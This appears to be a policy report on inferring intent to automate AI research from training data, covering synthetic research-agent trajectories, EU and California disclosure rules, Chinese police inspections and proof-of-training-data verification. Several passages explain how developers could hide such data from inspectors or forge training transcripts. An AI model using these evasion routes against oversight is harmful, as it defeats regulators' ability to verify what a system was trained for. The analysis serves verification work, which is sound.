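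The labels can also be misleading. The 42% of MidTool labeled as web pages includes 4.4 billion tokens from actual pages and 4.1 billion that a language model wrote from them. AI-written additions to the web, PDF and code sources total 7.7 billion tokens, or 38% of the data set. Some of these additions are multi-step examples of tool use, so the 9% labeled as trajectories leaves out part of the material that trains a model to act as an agent.

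Two of the mixtures, MidTool's and daVinci-Dev's, cover only the data added to models that Alibaba's Qwen group had already pretrained. An inspector with full access to both teams' data would still not have known what the Qwen models were pretrained on. Building on another developer's model is probably common among smaller developers, because pretraining costs so much more than the later stages.

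Technical limits also keep the share of trajectories low. Singhal and colleagues kept theirs to 10–15% because too much such data before fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. They saved their best trajectories for fine-tuning. An inspector who found a modest share in mid-training therefore could not conclude that the developer cared little about agents, or that the mid-training data contained the best examples.

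Larger models follow a similar pattern. Singhal and colleagues summarize reports on two open-weight Chinese models. GLM-5's mid-training used about 1.55 trillion tokens, of which 160 billion (about 10%) were software-engineering data made from roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training used trillions of tokens, including 600 billion from whole software projects in 370 programming languages. A rule that flagged models for training on 100 billion tokens of software data would have flagged both.

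Ordinary training data also changes quickly. Olmo 3's base-model data from late 2025 has no category for agent trajectories, whereas all four of the 2026 recipes use them. Singhal and colleagues have expanded their collection to about 90 billion tokens and plan to add more. An inspector who used Olmo 3 as the only reference would flag many ordinary coding models a year later.

Suppose trajectories appeared in every run aimed at automating AI research and in 90% of the runs that build commercial coding agents. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, so finding trajectories would raise the probability that a run is aimed at automating AI research from 20% to just under 22%. The 90% figure is a guess, but even if half of the commercial runs used trajectories, the ratio would be only 2.

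### What might stand out

More specific data could do better. Singhal and colleagues tested a model's ability to work out the final state of a file from its original version and a long list of changes. After a 10-billion-token training run with no records of such changes, the model got 1.3% of the files exactly right. When these records made up half of the data, it got 29.8%. Narrow data can build a narrow skill that a model otherwise lacks, even when the model has been trained on plenty of code.

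Jiang and colleagues found that their general mixture helped most with broad tool use, and they concluded that more exploratory tasks, such as searching deeply for information, probably need dedicated data. If AI research also needs dedicated data, a developer might have to include something more distinctive than pull requests, most obviously trajectories of machine-learning experiments. None of the four recipes lists these as a separate category.

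That category would still have unclear boundaries. Part of the daVinci-Dev data comes from the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub, which include the main software libraries for building neural networks, so some of the pull requests are almost certainly records of AI engineering. MidTool collected code from projects about AI agents because that code shows how models connect to tools. An inspector who searched either data set for AI development would find some, even though the product has a different purpose.

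Cai and colleagues present the opposite problem, since they openly set out to have AI help build AI. The "RSI" in their subtitle stands for recursive self-improvement. AI agents searched for faults in the training run, wrote programs to collect web pages, and developed the filters that selected data. The team says one complicated fault can take months to diagnose, but the agents helped it diagnose five in about a month. People still set priorities and approved fixes to the data.

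The resulting model's data still falls into familiar categories: web pages, code, papers, books, questions and answers, and agent trajectories. The self-improvement was in how the team worked, and the team defined the improving system as the whole project, including its researchers, agents and equipment. An inspector could read every training document without learning how much of the work the agents had done, and logs of the agents' activity would have been much better evidence of that.

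After light fine-tuning, the finished model, 801-30B, also did well at a task that matters for AI development, writing fast low-level programs for AI chips. It scored 77.6% on KernelBench, which tests this skill, while the best of the seven other models compared scored 44%. The models' training differed throughout, so the result does not show which data was responsible. But it is another reason for an inspector to be cautious about inferring a model's abilities from broad categories of training data.

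The difficulty is greater with commercial models whose data is secret. If one of them proved good at choosing AI experiments, outsiders could not tell why. The skill might have come from broad training in science, mathematics and programming, and an inspector would then find little unusual in the data. Or the developer might have added a large collection of records from real AI experiments, which could be easy to spot.

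## Data made to train AI research agents

Records of AI experiments are the training data most likely to show that a developer wants to automate AI research, and there is a published method for making them in bulk. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) wanted to train language models to run machine-learning experiments without human help. They argued that papers and finished code were of limited use because both leave out the failed experiments and the debugging. Recording people at work would have cost too much. They therefore had a strong model, OpenAI's GPT-5, invent research tasks and attempt them, and trained smaller models on the resulting records.

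### How ML-AutoResearch works

GPT-5 did almost all of the work:

1. It listed 1,000 machine-learning topics, such as finding anomalies in tables of data.
2. For each topic, it described a task and, where the task needed data, searched for a real dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. This step eliminated 86 topics.
3. It wrote starting code with a simple solution, called the baseline, and a script to score any later solution.
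4. It attempted each task once to check that everything ran. If something failed, it either repaired the code or rewrote it from scratch, then tried again. The system discarded tasks that kept failing, which left 555.
5. It then worked on each task many times on a computing cluster, with one chip per attempt and a target of 256 attempts. This produced about 34,000 trajectories.
6. The team kept high-scoring attempts of fewer than 32,768 tokens, about 17,000 in all. When they compared ways of selecting attempts, keeping only those that beat the baseline worked best.

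The check in step 4 tests only whether a task runs, so some of the tasks were very hard. GPT-5 never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks, and the rule of keeping only successful attempts removed every attempt at those. The smaller models therefore learned mostly from tasks that GPT-5 could solve.

The team fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the trajectories and gave them research tasks from existing tests. MLGym has 13 tasks, including predicting house prices, classifying images and training a small language model. MLAgentBench has similar tasks with different code and scoring. The table gives average scores over three test runs, and higher scores are better.

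| Model size (parameters) | MLGym, before | MLGym, after | MLAgentBench, before | MLAgentBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 | 0.973 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.126 | 0.420 |

The MLGym scores rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9%. When the team retrained the two larger models with different random seeds, the gains were 4.4% and 4.0%. The MLAgentBench gains are bigger but noisy. The three runs of the largest fine-tuned model scored 0.21, 0.47 and 0.58. In a third test, AutoResearch, an agent receives a small language model's training script and has to find better settings. The fine-tuned agents' first proposals improved the result by about 5%.

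Much of the improvement came from agents finishing the task more often. The original models often repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of turns, whereas the fine-tuned ones tried something else. On MLGym's language-model task, the 8-billion-parameter agent produced a valid result in one run out of three before fine-tuning and in all three afterwards. But the prediction error of the model it trained fell only from 4.931 to 4.919. Cai, Saeidi and Behl acknowledge that imitating GPT-5 teaches an agent to carry out and refine experiments, but does not directly train exploration or scientific novelty. Even data made specifically for research agents may therefore teach little about judging which experiments are worth running.

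### Research agents without research data

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave existing models tools and written instructions for preparing data, training a model, evaluating it, and keeping a log from which to plan the next attempt. It did not train the agent itself, although its subtitle, "Teaching Language Models to Improve Language Models Autonomously", could also describe a dataset made for that purpose.

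AutoTrainess was tested on PostTrainBench, in which an agent gets a small pretrained model, a single chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a particular test, such as mathematics or medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 23.2 with ordinary command-line tools and 26.9 with AutoTrainess. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, went from 12.1 to 19.6. The developers' own fine-tuned versions of the small models averaged 51.1.

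The tools made DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 60% better at the task without any change to its weights. An inspector who read all of its training data would have learned nothing about these tools.

The small models' training data would not have revealed much either. In one run, the agent assembled medical conversations and wrote examples about preventive care and travel health. In another, it collected exercises in polishing and rewriting prose. Both datasets would look like ordinary chatbot training data, although an AI system had chosen them and run the training.

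*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach with AiScientist, which divides a project among several AI agents that share a set of files. AiScientist used general models without special training. One of them, GLM-5, had a lot of software-engineering data in its mid-training. On a set of competition-style machine-learning tasks, AiScientist with GLM-5 reached medal level 82% of the time, almost 17 percentage points above the best comparable system using the same model.

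These results give an inspector less reason to conclude that a model trained without records of AI experiments isn't meant to do AI research. A developer could leave out every such record and still have a useful research agent if the general model was good and the tools were well made. Adding the records to a system with good tools might still help a lot, but neither team tested that combination.

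### What a research trajectory contains

A trajectory in ML-AutoResearch starts with the task description. The agent then alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, such as reading a file, editing code, running a command or submitting a solution. Each action is followed by its result, such as an error message, the output of a training run or a score. The agent can submit several solutions, and its best score counts.

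Researchers use the same format for software-repair agents. The label "software-agent trajectories" would be loosely accurate for these records, so an inspector would have to read the contents to tell the two apart.

Data made to train research agents differs in content from data on ordinary software work. An agent fixing a bug is usually finished when its code passes a set of tests, while a research agent gets a score that could always be better. A poor score could come from the data, the training settings, the model's design or a programming error, and finding the cause may take hours. AutoTrainess requires the agent to classify each of the main failures as a problem with the data, the training, or the way the model receives and answers questions. Software trajectories seldom contain this kind of diagnosis.

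Research trajectories also contain many experiments that led nowhere. In one set of AutoTrainess runs, the agent moved from training to evaluation 111 times and kept only 7 improvements. Yu and colleagues also found that over the ten hours, the agent went from measuring the untrained model and matching the test's format to creating new training data, and later spent more time studying the remaining errors. Across all the runs, it continued training from its best model so far 322 times and restarted from the original model 133 times.

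The comparison below is a rough judgment of how common each feature would be in three kinds of trajectory, based on what the tasks require.

| Feature | Fixing software | Data science | Improving language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code and running commands | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Launching a training run | Rare | Usual | Usual |
| Reading loss curves, which track prediction error during training | Rare | Common | Usual |
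| Choosing the next experiment from earlier scores | Rare | Usual | Usual |
| Deciding which checkpoint to continue from | Rare | Occasional | Usual |
| Writing example conversations to train on | Rare | Rare | Common |

An automated search could probably tell research trajectories from software repair fairly easily by looking for training commands and long series of scores. Data science is much harder to distinguish from research, because it involves the same cycle of training a model, checking the score and trying again. An inspector would do better to look for work on language models, which is closer to the activity that worries governments.

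### Innocent explanations

Many businesses want an agent that can build a model to predict sales or detect fraud. On a task to detect insulting comments, AiScientist ran 74 rounds of experiments over 23 hours without human help and raised its score on a standard measure of accuracy from 0.903 to 0.982. A company selling data-analysis software would want to train on such records. When Cai, Saeidi and Behl asked GPT-5 for tasks, most of the examples they showed it were similarly mundane, including judging whether film reviews were positive and recognizing spoken commands.

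General scientific assistants are another likely source of such data. Biologists and physicists train models on their own measurements, and an assistant that helped them would need practice running experiments and interpreting the scores. Even records about improving language models have an ordinary use, because many companies adapt small models to their own business and would pay for an agent that could do this for them.

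Academic work raises a different problem, because training data can correctly indicate a developer's aim but reveal very little about the danger, which also depends on how capable the model is and how much computing the developer has. ML-AutoResearch openly aims to train agents for machine-learning research, so an inspector who inferred that aim from its data would be right. But two of its three authors did the work as interns at Microsoft, and the largest model they trained had 14 billion parameters.

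Records of machine-learning experiments could be much weaker evidence that a model is intended to automate AI research if developers also use them to train data-science agents and scientific assistants. For example, if 60% of training runs aimed at automating AI research contained such records, and 30% of runs for these other products did, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. Nobody has published the real percentages. Records of work on language models would probably give a higher ratio, but it would fall as more companies sold agents that fine-tune models.

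### Why a small amount can matter

The 17,000 trajectories in ML-AutoResearch have fewer than 32,768 tokens each, so they total less than 560 million tokens, or under 0.01% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. A summary that rounded each source to the nearest tenth of a percent would show a source this small as zero.

Such a small amount of data can have an effect because language models already have most of the relevant knowledge from training on large amounts of text about machine learning and programming. The smaller models lacked practice in acting on results, and a few thousand examples of not getting stuck can help considerably. The data also comes at the end of training, when it isn't mixed with other data.

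The attempts in step 5 may not require a model as strong as GPT-5. In a further experiment, the team instead used Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Only 2,100 of its trajectories survived selection. Models fine-tuned on them scored about 3% higher on MLGym on average, but this is weak evidence because, for the 8-billion-parameter model, one of the three test runs improved clearly, one got worse and one hardly changed. GPT-5 had also created and checked the tasks. Still, a developer who lost access to the best commercial models could probably continue making data of this kind.

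Because the process is automatic, a developer could also show an inspector a training set with no experiment records and generate the records afterwards. Reinforcement learning, which Cai, Saeidi and Behl call a natural next step, would leave an inspector even less to find. The model would write its own trajectories during training, so the developer would need to store only the 555 tasks, each with a description, some starting code, a scoring script and usually a link to public data. An inspector should therefore ask for the tasks and scoring scripts as well as the training text, and look for scripts that reward a model for training another model well.

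Larger collections would be harder to hide, because each research trajectory requires real experiments. The 801-30B team made about 2 million software trajectories. A million research trajectories, each as long as AiScientist's 23-hour run on one chip, would occupy about 2,600 chips for a year. Shorter tasks would need far less computing, and a developer that already runs thousands of experiments could save the records. But if a newcomer built such a collection from scratch, the computing might be easier to notice than the data.

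### A developer's own code and logs

The data most specific to AI research agents would be the private code, experiment logs and researcher discussions of a company that builds leading AI models. These show which ideas the company tried, what failed at large scale and why it chose the next run. Little of this data is public, and most ordinary customers would have no use for it.

Logs like the one AutoTrainess keeps could be useful training data. After each attempt, the agent records its reason for the attempt, the starting checkpoint and data, the settings, the result, its analysis and the next step. A company whose staff or agents kept similar notes would already have examples of experimental judgment, including the failures that published papers omit.

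Of these records, code is the weakest evidence of intent to automate research, because any software company might train an assistant on its own code to help its engineers. At an AI company, that assistant would learn how to train AI models, since much of the code does that. Experiment logs and arguments about which design to scale up are harder to explain this way, because an assistant can help with code without knowing why the company abandoned an idea. If an inspector found large amounts of such logs and arguments in a major model's training data, that would be better evidence of an intention to automate research than anything in the published datasets.

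But the company could benefit from its records without training on them. AiScientist's agents keep their plans, results and diagnoses in shared files and read them when needed. When Chen, Chen and colleagues removed this system of files, the share of competition tasks on which AiScientist reached medal level fell by 32 percentage points. A company could let its agents search years of internal records in the same way, and inspecting the training data would not reveal this.

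Public accounts of an AI company training a model on its own experiment logs are hard to find. ML-AutoResearch relies on public datasets and invented tasks rather than company logs. A company that did train on its logs would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

A disclosure by OpenAI in November 2026 is easy to mistake for such an account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, it comes from taking the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, taking the negative natural logarithm, and averaging over the text:

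log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower score is better. Pachocki gives a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that later models have gone below 0.8. Scores of 0.99 and 0.8 correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 45% for the correct token.

The test text came from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes it as a fixed dataset held out from the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that log-perplexity across 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

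None of this shows that OpenAI trained its models on its own code. A held-out test requires the company to keep the code used in the test out of training, but it could still train on the rest. The faster improvement could also have come from better training methods or more public code in the data mixture. Raschka lists how much code to include among the unglamorous decisions that may still improve pretraining.

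Log-perplexity would also miss most of the data discussed here. OpenAI measures it before post-training, so fine-tuning on research trajectories would not affect it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that log-perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on it, although they came out almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

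Pachocki wrote that publishing even these summary scores took some consideration because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The underlying records would reveal much more. When the evaluation organization METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

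A developer thus has most reason to withhold the records from which an inspector could learn most about its aim. Outsiders may still see some of them under confidentiality. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several outside organizations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams.

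## Disclosure laws and state inspections of training data

Governments already make companies disclose some information about training data, mainly to protect copyright, privacy and consumers. Neither the European Union's disclosure form nor California's disclosure law mentions automated AI research. A developer's disclosures could still reveal an interest in automating AI research if the rules required enough detail.

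### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the model's training content. The rule also covers free, openly released models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for the summary. Companies have had to publish the summary for new models since August 2, 2025, and have until August 2, 2027 for older ones. A company that keeps training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary significantly.

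The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the office's powers, which include requesting documents, getting access to models, ordering corrections, and fining a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool that people who work with AI companies can use to report violations.

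The office can check that a company filled in the summary form correctly, but it does not check whether particular content went into the model. Neither the EU nor California requires technical proof that a summary is true. A company that left something out would probably have more to fear from a whistleblower than from a routine review.

The Commission says the summary should help copyright owners enforce their rights, help people protect their personal data, let businesses judge how diverse a model's data is, support research, and make markets more competitive. Of these aims, research is the closest to safety, because it includes studying the risks associated with the data. The Commission weighed these benefits against the protection of trade secrets and let companies keep the details of how they select data and train models confidential.

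The form covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid disclosure by moving data to a later stage. It does not cover material that a finished model looks up while working. For example, if a company's research agents searched its old experiment logs but were not trained on them, the company would not have to mention the logs.

The form does not require companies to disclose their data mixture. For text, they pick one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so it would include both Olmo 3's pretraining data and daVinci-Dev's far smaller mid-training data.

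The company then describes its sources, in varying detail:

- For free public datasets, it must name and link to each large one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type in the training set. It can describe the smaller ones in general terms.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it states only that it has such licenses and whether they cover text, images or other media. It names other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.
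- For web pages that it collected itself, it names its crawlers (the programs that fetch the pages), gives the dates and describes the kinds of sites. It also lists the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For user data, it states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
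- For synthetic data, it states whether it trained on another AI model's outputs, what type of media they were and which models produced them.
- For everything else, such as digitized books or examples that people labeled, it writes a short description.

The list of web domains is the most detailed of these, but it would not help much to identify models intended for automated research, because sites such as GitHub would probably appear on the list for almost any large model that can program.

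The last part of the form deals with copyright and the removal of illegal content. In that part, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) does not require companies to describe "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", which an inspector would most want to know about.

### Filling in the form for an invented run

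Suppose a developer trains a model on 12 trillion tokens of text. One percent, or 120 billion tokens, is machine-learning research trajectories that the developer made by having its own unreleased model run experiments. This is more than 200 times as much text as the ML-AutoResearch collection, so it should be a fairly easy case for a disclosure rule. The other 99% is web pages from the developer's own crawler (60%), public datasets (25%), licensed books and papers (5%), and other synthetic text (9%).

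| Part of the form | A truthful answer | What it reveals about the trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| Types of content | Web text, scientific text, source code | Nothing |
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones | Nothing |
| Licensed data | Yes, text | Nothing |
| Web pages | Crawler, dates, kinds of sites, top domains | Nothing |
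| User data | No | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | Yes, text, from an unreleased model | That some synthetic text exists, but not its subject |
| Other sources | No | Nothing |
| Illegal content | A general description of the filters | Nothing |

Only the synthetic-data answer covers the trajectories, and the developer's other synthetic text would require the same answer anyway. The developer could delete all 120 billion tokens of trajectories, train on the remaining 11.88 trillion and submit an identical form. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an inspector who began with a 20% suspicion would still have it after reading the form. The answers could also stay the same if trajectories made up half of the run, because the synthetic-data section does not require an amount.

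The form would reveal more if another organization had published the trajectories as a free dataset. The developer's public data would then total 3.12 trillion tokens, and the 3% threshold would be about 94 billion. The trajectories would exceed that, so the developer would have to name the dataset and link to it, and anyone could read it. They would exceed the threshold only because the run contains fairly little public data. If public datasets made up more than a third of the text, a dataset with 1% of the total would fall below the threshold.

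Experiment logs and discussions written by the developer's own researchers would belong under "other sources". Such records are probably the best evidence of intent, so this short description might be the most useful part of the form. A guarded company might write "internal technical documents" instead of mentioning records of its AI experiments, and it is unclear whether the AI Office would object.

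The form does not cover reinforcement learning well. Its synthetic-data section covers outputs from another model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns largely from its own attempts. The tasks and scoring scripts arguably belong under other sources, but the examples there mention only people's contributions to reinforcement learning. A developer could easily decide that it need not disclose automatically scored research tasks.

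The summary also gives inspectors little early warning, because it is due only when the model reaches the market. A company that built an automated researcher only for its own use might never have to publish a summary.

### California's question about purpose

California comes closer to requiring developers to disclose their aims. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that are available to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of the training data that covers twelve items, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

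Developers must describe how the datasets "further the intended purpose" of the system, explain why they cleaned or modified the data, and give the dates when they first used each dataset. They must also state whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to explain why.

The developer of the invented run could answer the question about purpose truthfully without mentioning AI research. It could write that the data helps the product reason, write code and finish long tasks. A company with an ordinary coding assistant would write much the same thing. The law is about the purpose of a product, and a product can have an ordinary purpose even if its developer also plans to use the underlying model for research.

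The law also excludes the systems that would matter most. It covers developers who make systems for members of the public, so it would not apply to a research system that a company kept to itself. It exempts systems built for national security or defense that only a federal agency can use, and a secret government project would qualify for that exemption. Its text does not name an enforcer or set a penalty.

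Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that companies have published little under either law. OpenAI's California disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers, a description that would fit most large commercial models. xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

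### What the summaries leave out

Supporters of these laws mostly want to help people outside the companies protect their interests. A publisher could learn that a developer had scraped its website, and a privacy campaigner could find out whether a company had trained on its users' conversations. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) summarizes the California Assembly's analysis, which said that the state's law would also let consumers compare competing systems and decide how much to trust them.

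A fairly short list of sources can serve some of these purposes. For example, a publisher who wants payment needs to know that a developer took its articles, but not why.

Orr thinks the laws fail even at their own aims. He points out that copyright holders cannot learn from OpenAI's disclosure whether their work is in the data, and he compares such statements to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. His main objection is that even a much more detailed list of contents would not explain the decisions behind a dataset. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favor older, well-connected, English-language sites.

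Orr is mainly concerned with bias and with people's power to contest how companies use their data. But his distinction between what is in a dataset and why it is there matters even more when investigating a developer's aim, because a product and a research system can share much of their data.

Adding a question about reasons would not solve this. Orr also argues that existing documentation turns a messy series of decisions into a tidy story after the fact, and a company with something to hide would have even more reason to tidy it. Records made at the time, such as the tests a developer used to choose its data mixture, would be better evidence. They would be harder to disguise than a statement of purpose if the inspector could also see the results. Neither law requires developers to disclose these records.

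### Police inspections in China

China's government has gone beyond disclosure requirements by inspecting AI companies. On December 6, 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published findings from a year of inspections by local police, which covered AI models and services that companies had registered with the state. The technology site ITHome reported the findings at length in *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sourcing, labeling or use of training data. One leading developer left the qualifications and training of its data labelers to outside suppliers and knew nothing about either.

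The 60% figure is hard to interpret. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the bureau did not say how many companies it inspected, name any of them or announce penalties. The bureau also did not separate minor record-keeping failures from serious violations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 AI services had completed its main filing process by October 31. Another 955 applications, which run on models that had already completed that process, had completed a simpler registration. The police may have inspected most of these or only a small fraction.

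The bureau grouped its findings under three headings:

- Information security covered the use of AI to produce rumors and commit fraud.
- Network security covered weak passwords, unauthorized access, leaked credentials, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads.
- Data security covered missing registrations, training data of unknown origin, and privacy policies that did not match what companies did. More than 200 services had also not followed China's cybersecurity grading scheme.

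The inspectors did not test what abilities developers intended their models to have, and the bureau did not mention automated AI research in its findings. A company could have passed with well-documented records of AI experiments or failed because of careless labeling contracts for an ordinary chatbot. The results therefore don't show how many Chinese companies are trying to automate AI research.

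Because the police chose companies from a register, they would also have missed many research systems. China's filing and registration rules apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, so a model that a company used only in its own laboratory would not normally be on the register.

The Cyberspace Administration ran a separate campaign in 2026 against problems including missing registrations, weak content filters and data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data). This campaign also had nothing to do with intended capabilities. Wang Xuemei writes in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) that the regulator removed more than 14,000 AI products and nine illegal open datasets in the first phase.

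The police bureau's recommendations could be more useful to an inspector than its findings. The bureau wants companies to track data from its source onward and log how they use it, so that they can explain both. It also warned that if a company cannot prove it followed its own rules, police may treat those rules as evidence of poor management. An inspector could use a reliable log to see which datasets went into which training run, and perhaps to learn that a collection of experiment records went into a major model. But the bureau seems to have wanted the log to check that companies handle data properly, and a company could falsify it to deceive an inspector.

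These were also Chinese police inspecting companies in China. An American inspector checking an international agreement would not have the same powers there, and Chinese companies would have much stronger reasons to withhold their data.

### Disclosing the use of AI in research

In October 2026 the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal does not cover training data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work. At the time, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

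Americans for Responsible Innovation had published a related blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. Under it, developers would report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on the automation of their AI research. The reports would focus on measurements that an auditor could check, and would also describe how far people still oversee the work. Developers would have to report any major change within four business days.

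In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls for companies to publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and for Congress to require transparency about how they manage those risks. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year.

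Asking companies about the activity would reveal cases that training data does not, such as the work of the AI agents that helped build 801-30B, or of the existing models that AutoTrainess equipped for research. In both cases, a company could report what its agents did, and an auditor could check the report against the agents' logs.

Deciding what to measure would be hard, because AI already helps with research at many companies and the change from assistance to automation is gradual. One option is the share of experiments that AI systems choose and run without a person's approval. A steady rise over several quarters would be more informative than any single figure. But a company would have nothing to report until its agents started work, whereas training data might reveal a plan while the company was still building the model.

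Disclosure to Washington would also do little for deterrence between states. If the reports stayed confidential, as the August blueprint proposed, China would still have to guess which American projects were dangerous, unless the United States shared the reports and China had reason to believe them.

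## Proof-of-training-data: checking that the declared data was the data used

A developer can lie on a disclosure form or falsify a log of its data, but the data's effect on the model is harder to fake, because training on different text produces different weights (the numbers that make up the model). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed using this fact to test a developer's claims, and named the problem proof-of-training-data. The goal was a set of tests that a developer would very probably pass if it declared its true dataset and very probably fail if it declared a different one.

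The most obvious test is to train the model again on the declared data. But a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Even with the same data, retraining would produce slightly different weights, because small variations in how chips calculate add up over a long run.

Choi and colleagues based proof-of-training-data on proof-of-learning, a 2021 technique for settling who owns a model. The claimed owner hands over saved copies of the model from different points in training, and a verifier repeats the training between a few of them. Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who use less computing than the original training took, since a thief who needed more might as well train a model. A state hiding a research project might be willing to exceed that amount, so proof-of-training-data also has to work against forgers who use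 more computing than the original training took.

### What the verifier does

The prover hands over a training transcript. It contains the data in the order the model read it, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The training between two neighboring checkpoints is a segment. The verifier then does the following:

1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the finished model.
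2. Compute a number, the seed, from the data, and check that the starting weights and the order of the data follow from it.
3. In every segment, sample about 1% of the text and test whether the model at the end of the segment fits this text unusually well.
4. Look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far, or in which the model's error on held-out text jumped.
5. Retrain the suspicious segments and a few others chosen at random, and compare the results with the declared checkpoints.

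Retraining gives the strongest evidence. The verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, trains it on the declared text, and calculates:

retraining error = distance between the retrained and declared weights ÷ average distance the two moved during the segment

The error is a little above zero even for an honest prover, so the verifier has to choose a tolerance. Retraining a segment also takes as much compute as the prover used for it, so the verifier can retrain only a few. The tests that need less compute help the verifier choose which ones.

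The test of fit works because a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this using the loss, which is the model's prediction error:

memorization of a passage = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

For example, if a checkpoint had an average loss of 3.20 on held-out text and 3.12 on a passage, its memorization of the passage would be 0.08. Memorization normally jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage, then fades. If the prover made up a checkpoint without doing the training, the jump is missing.

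These measurements take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. Computing the loss on a passage takes about a third of the compute needed to train on it, and the verifier makes four rounds of measurements per segment, each on 1% as much text as the segment contains (4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%).

### Why the prover cannot invent a dataset afterwards

A prover with plenty of computing power could try to construct a false training history that leads to the finished model. It could pick starting weights so close to the finished ones that a little training on harmless text would produce the finished model. It could also use its knowledge of the model's current weights to write text that pushes them in a chosen direction. Even ordinary text can have this effect if the prover carefully chooses its order. Retraining would not expose these tricks, because the declared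 text would produce the declared checkpoints.

The seed is meant to rule them out. The prover computes it with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins codes end to end. The prover chooses the number r, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known generators then turn the seed s into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the data.

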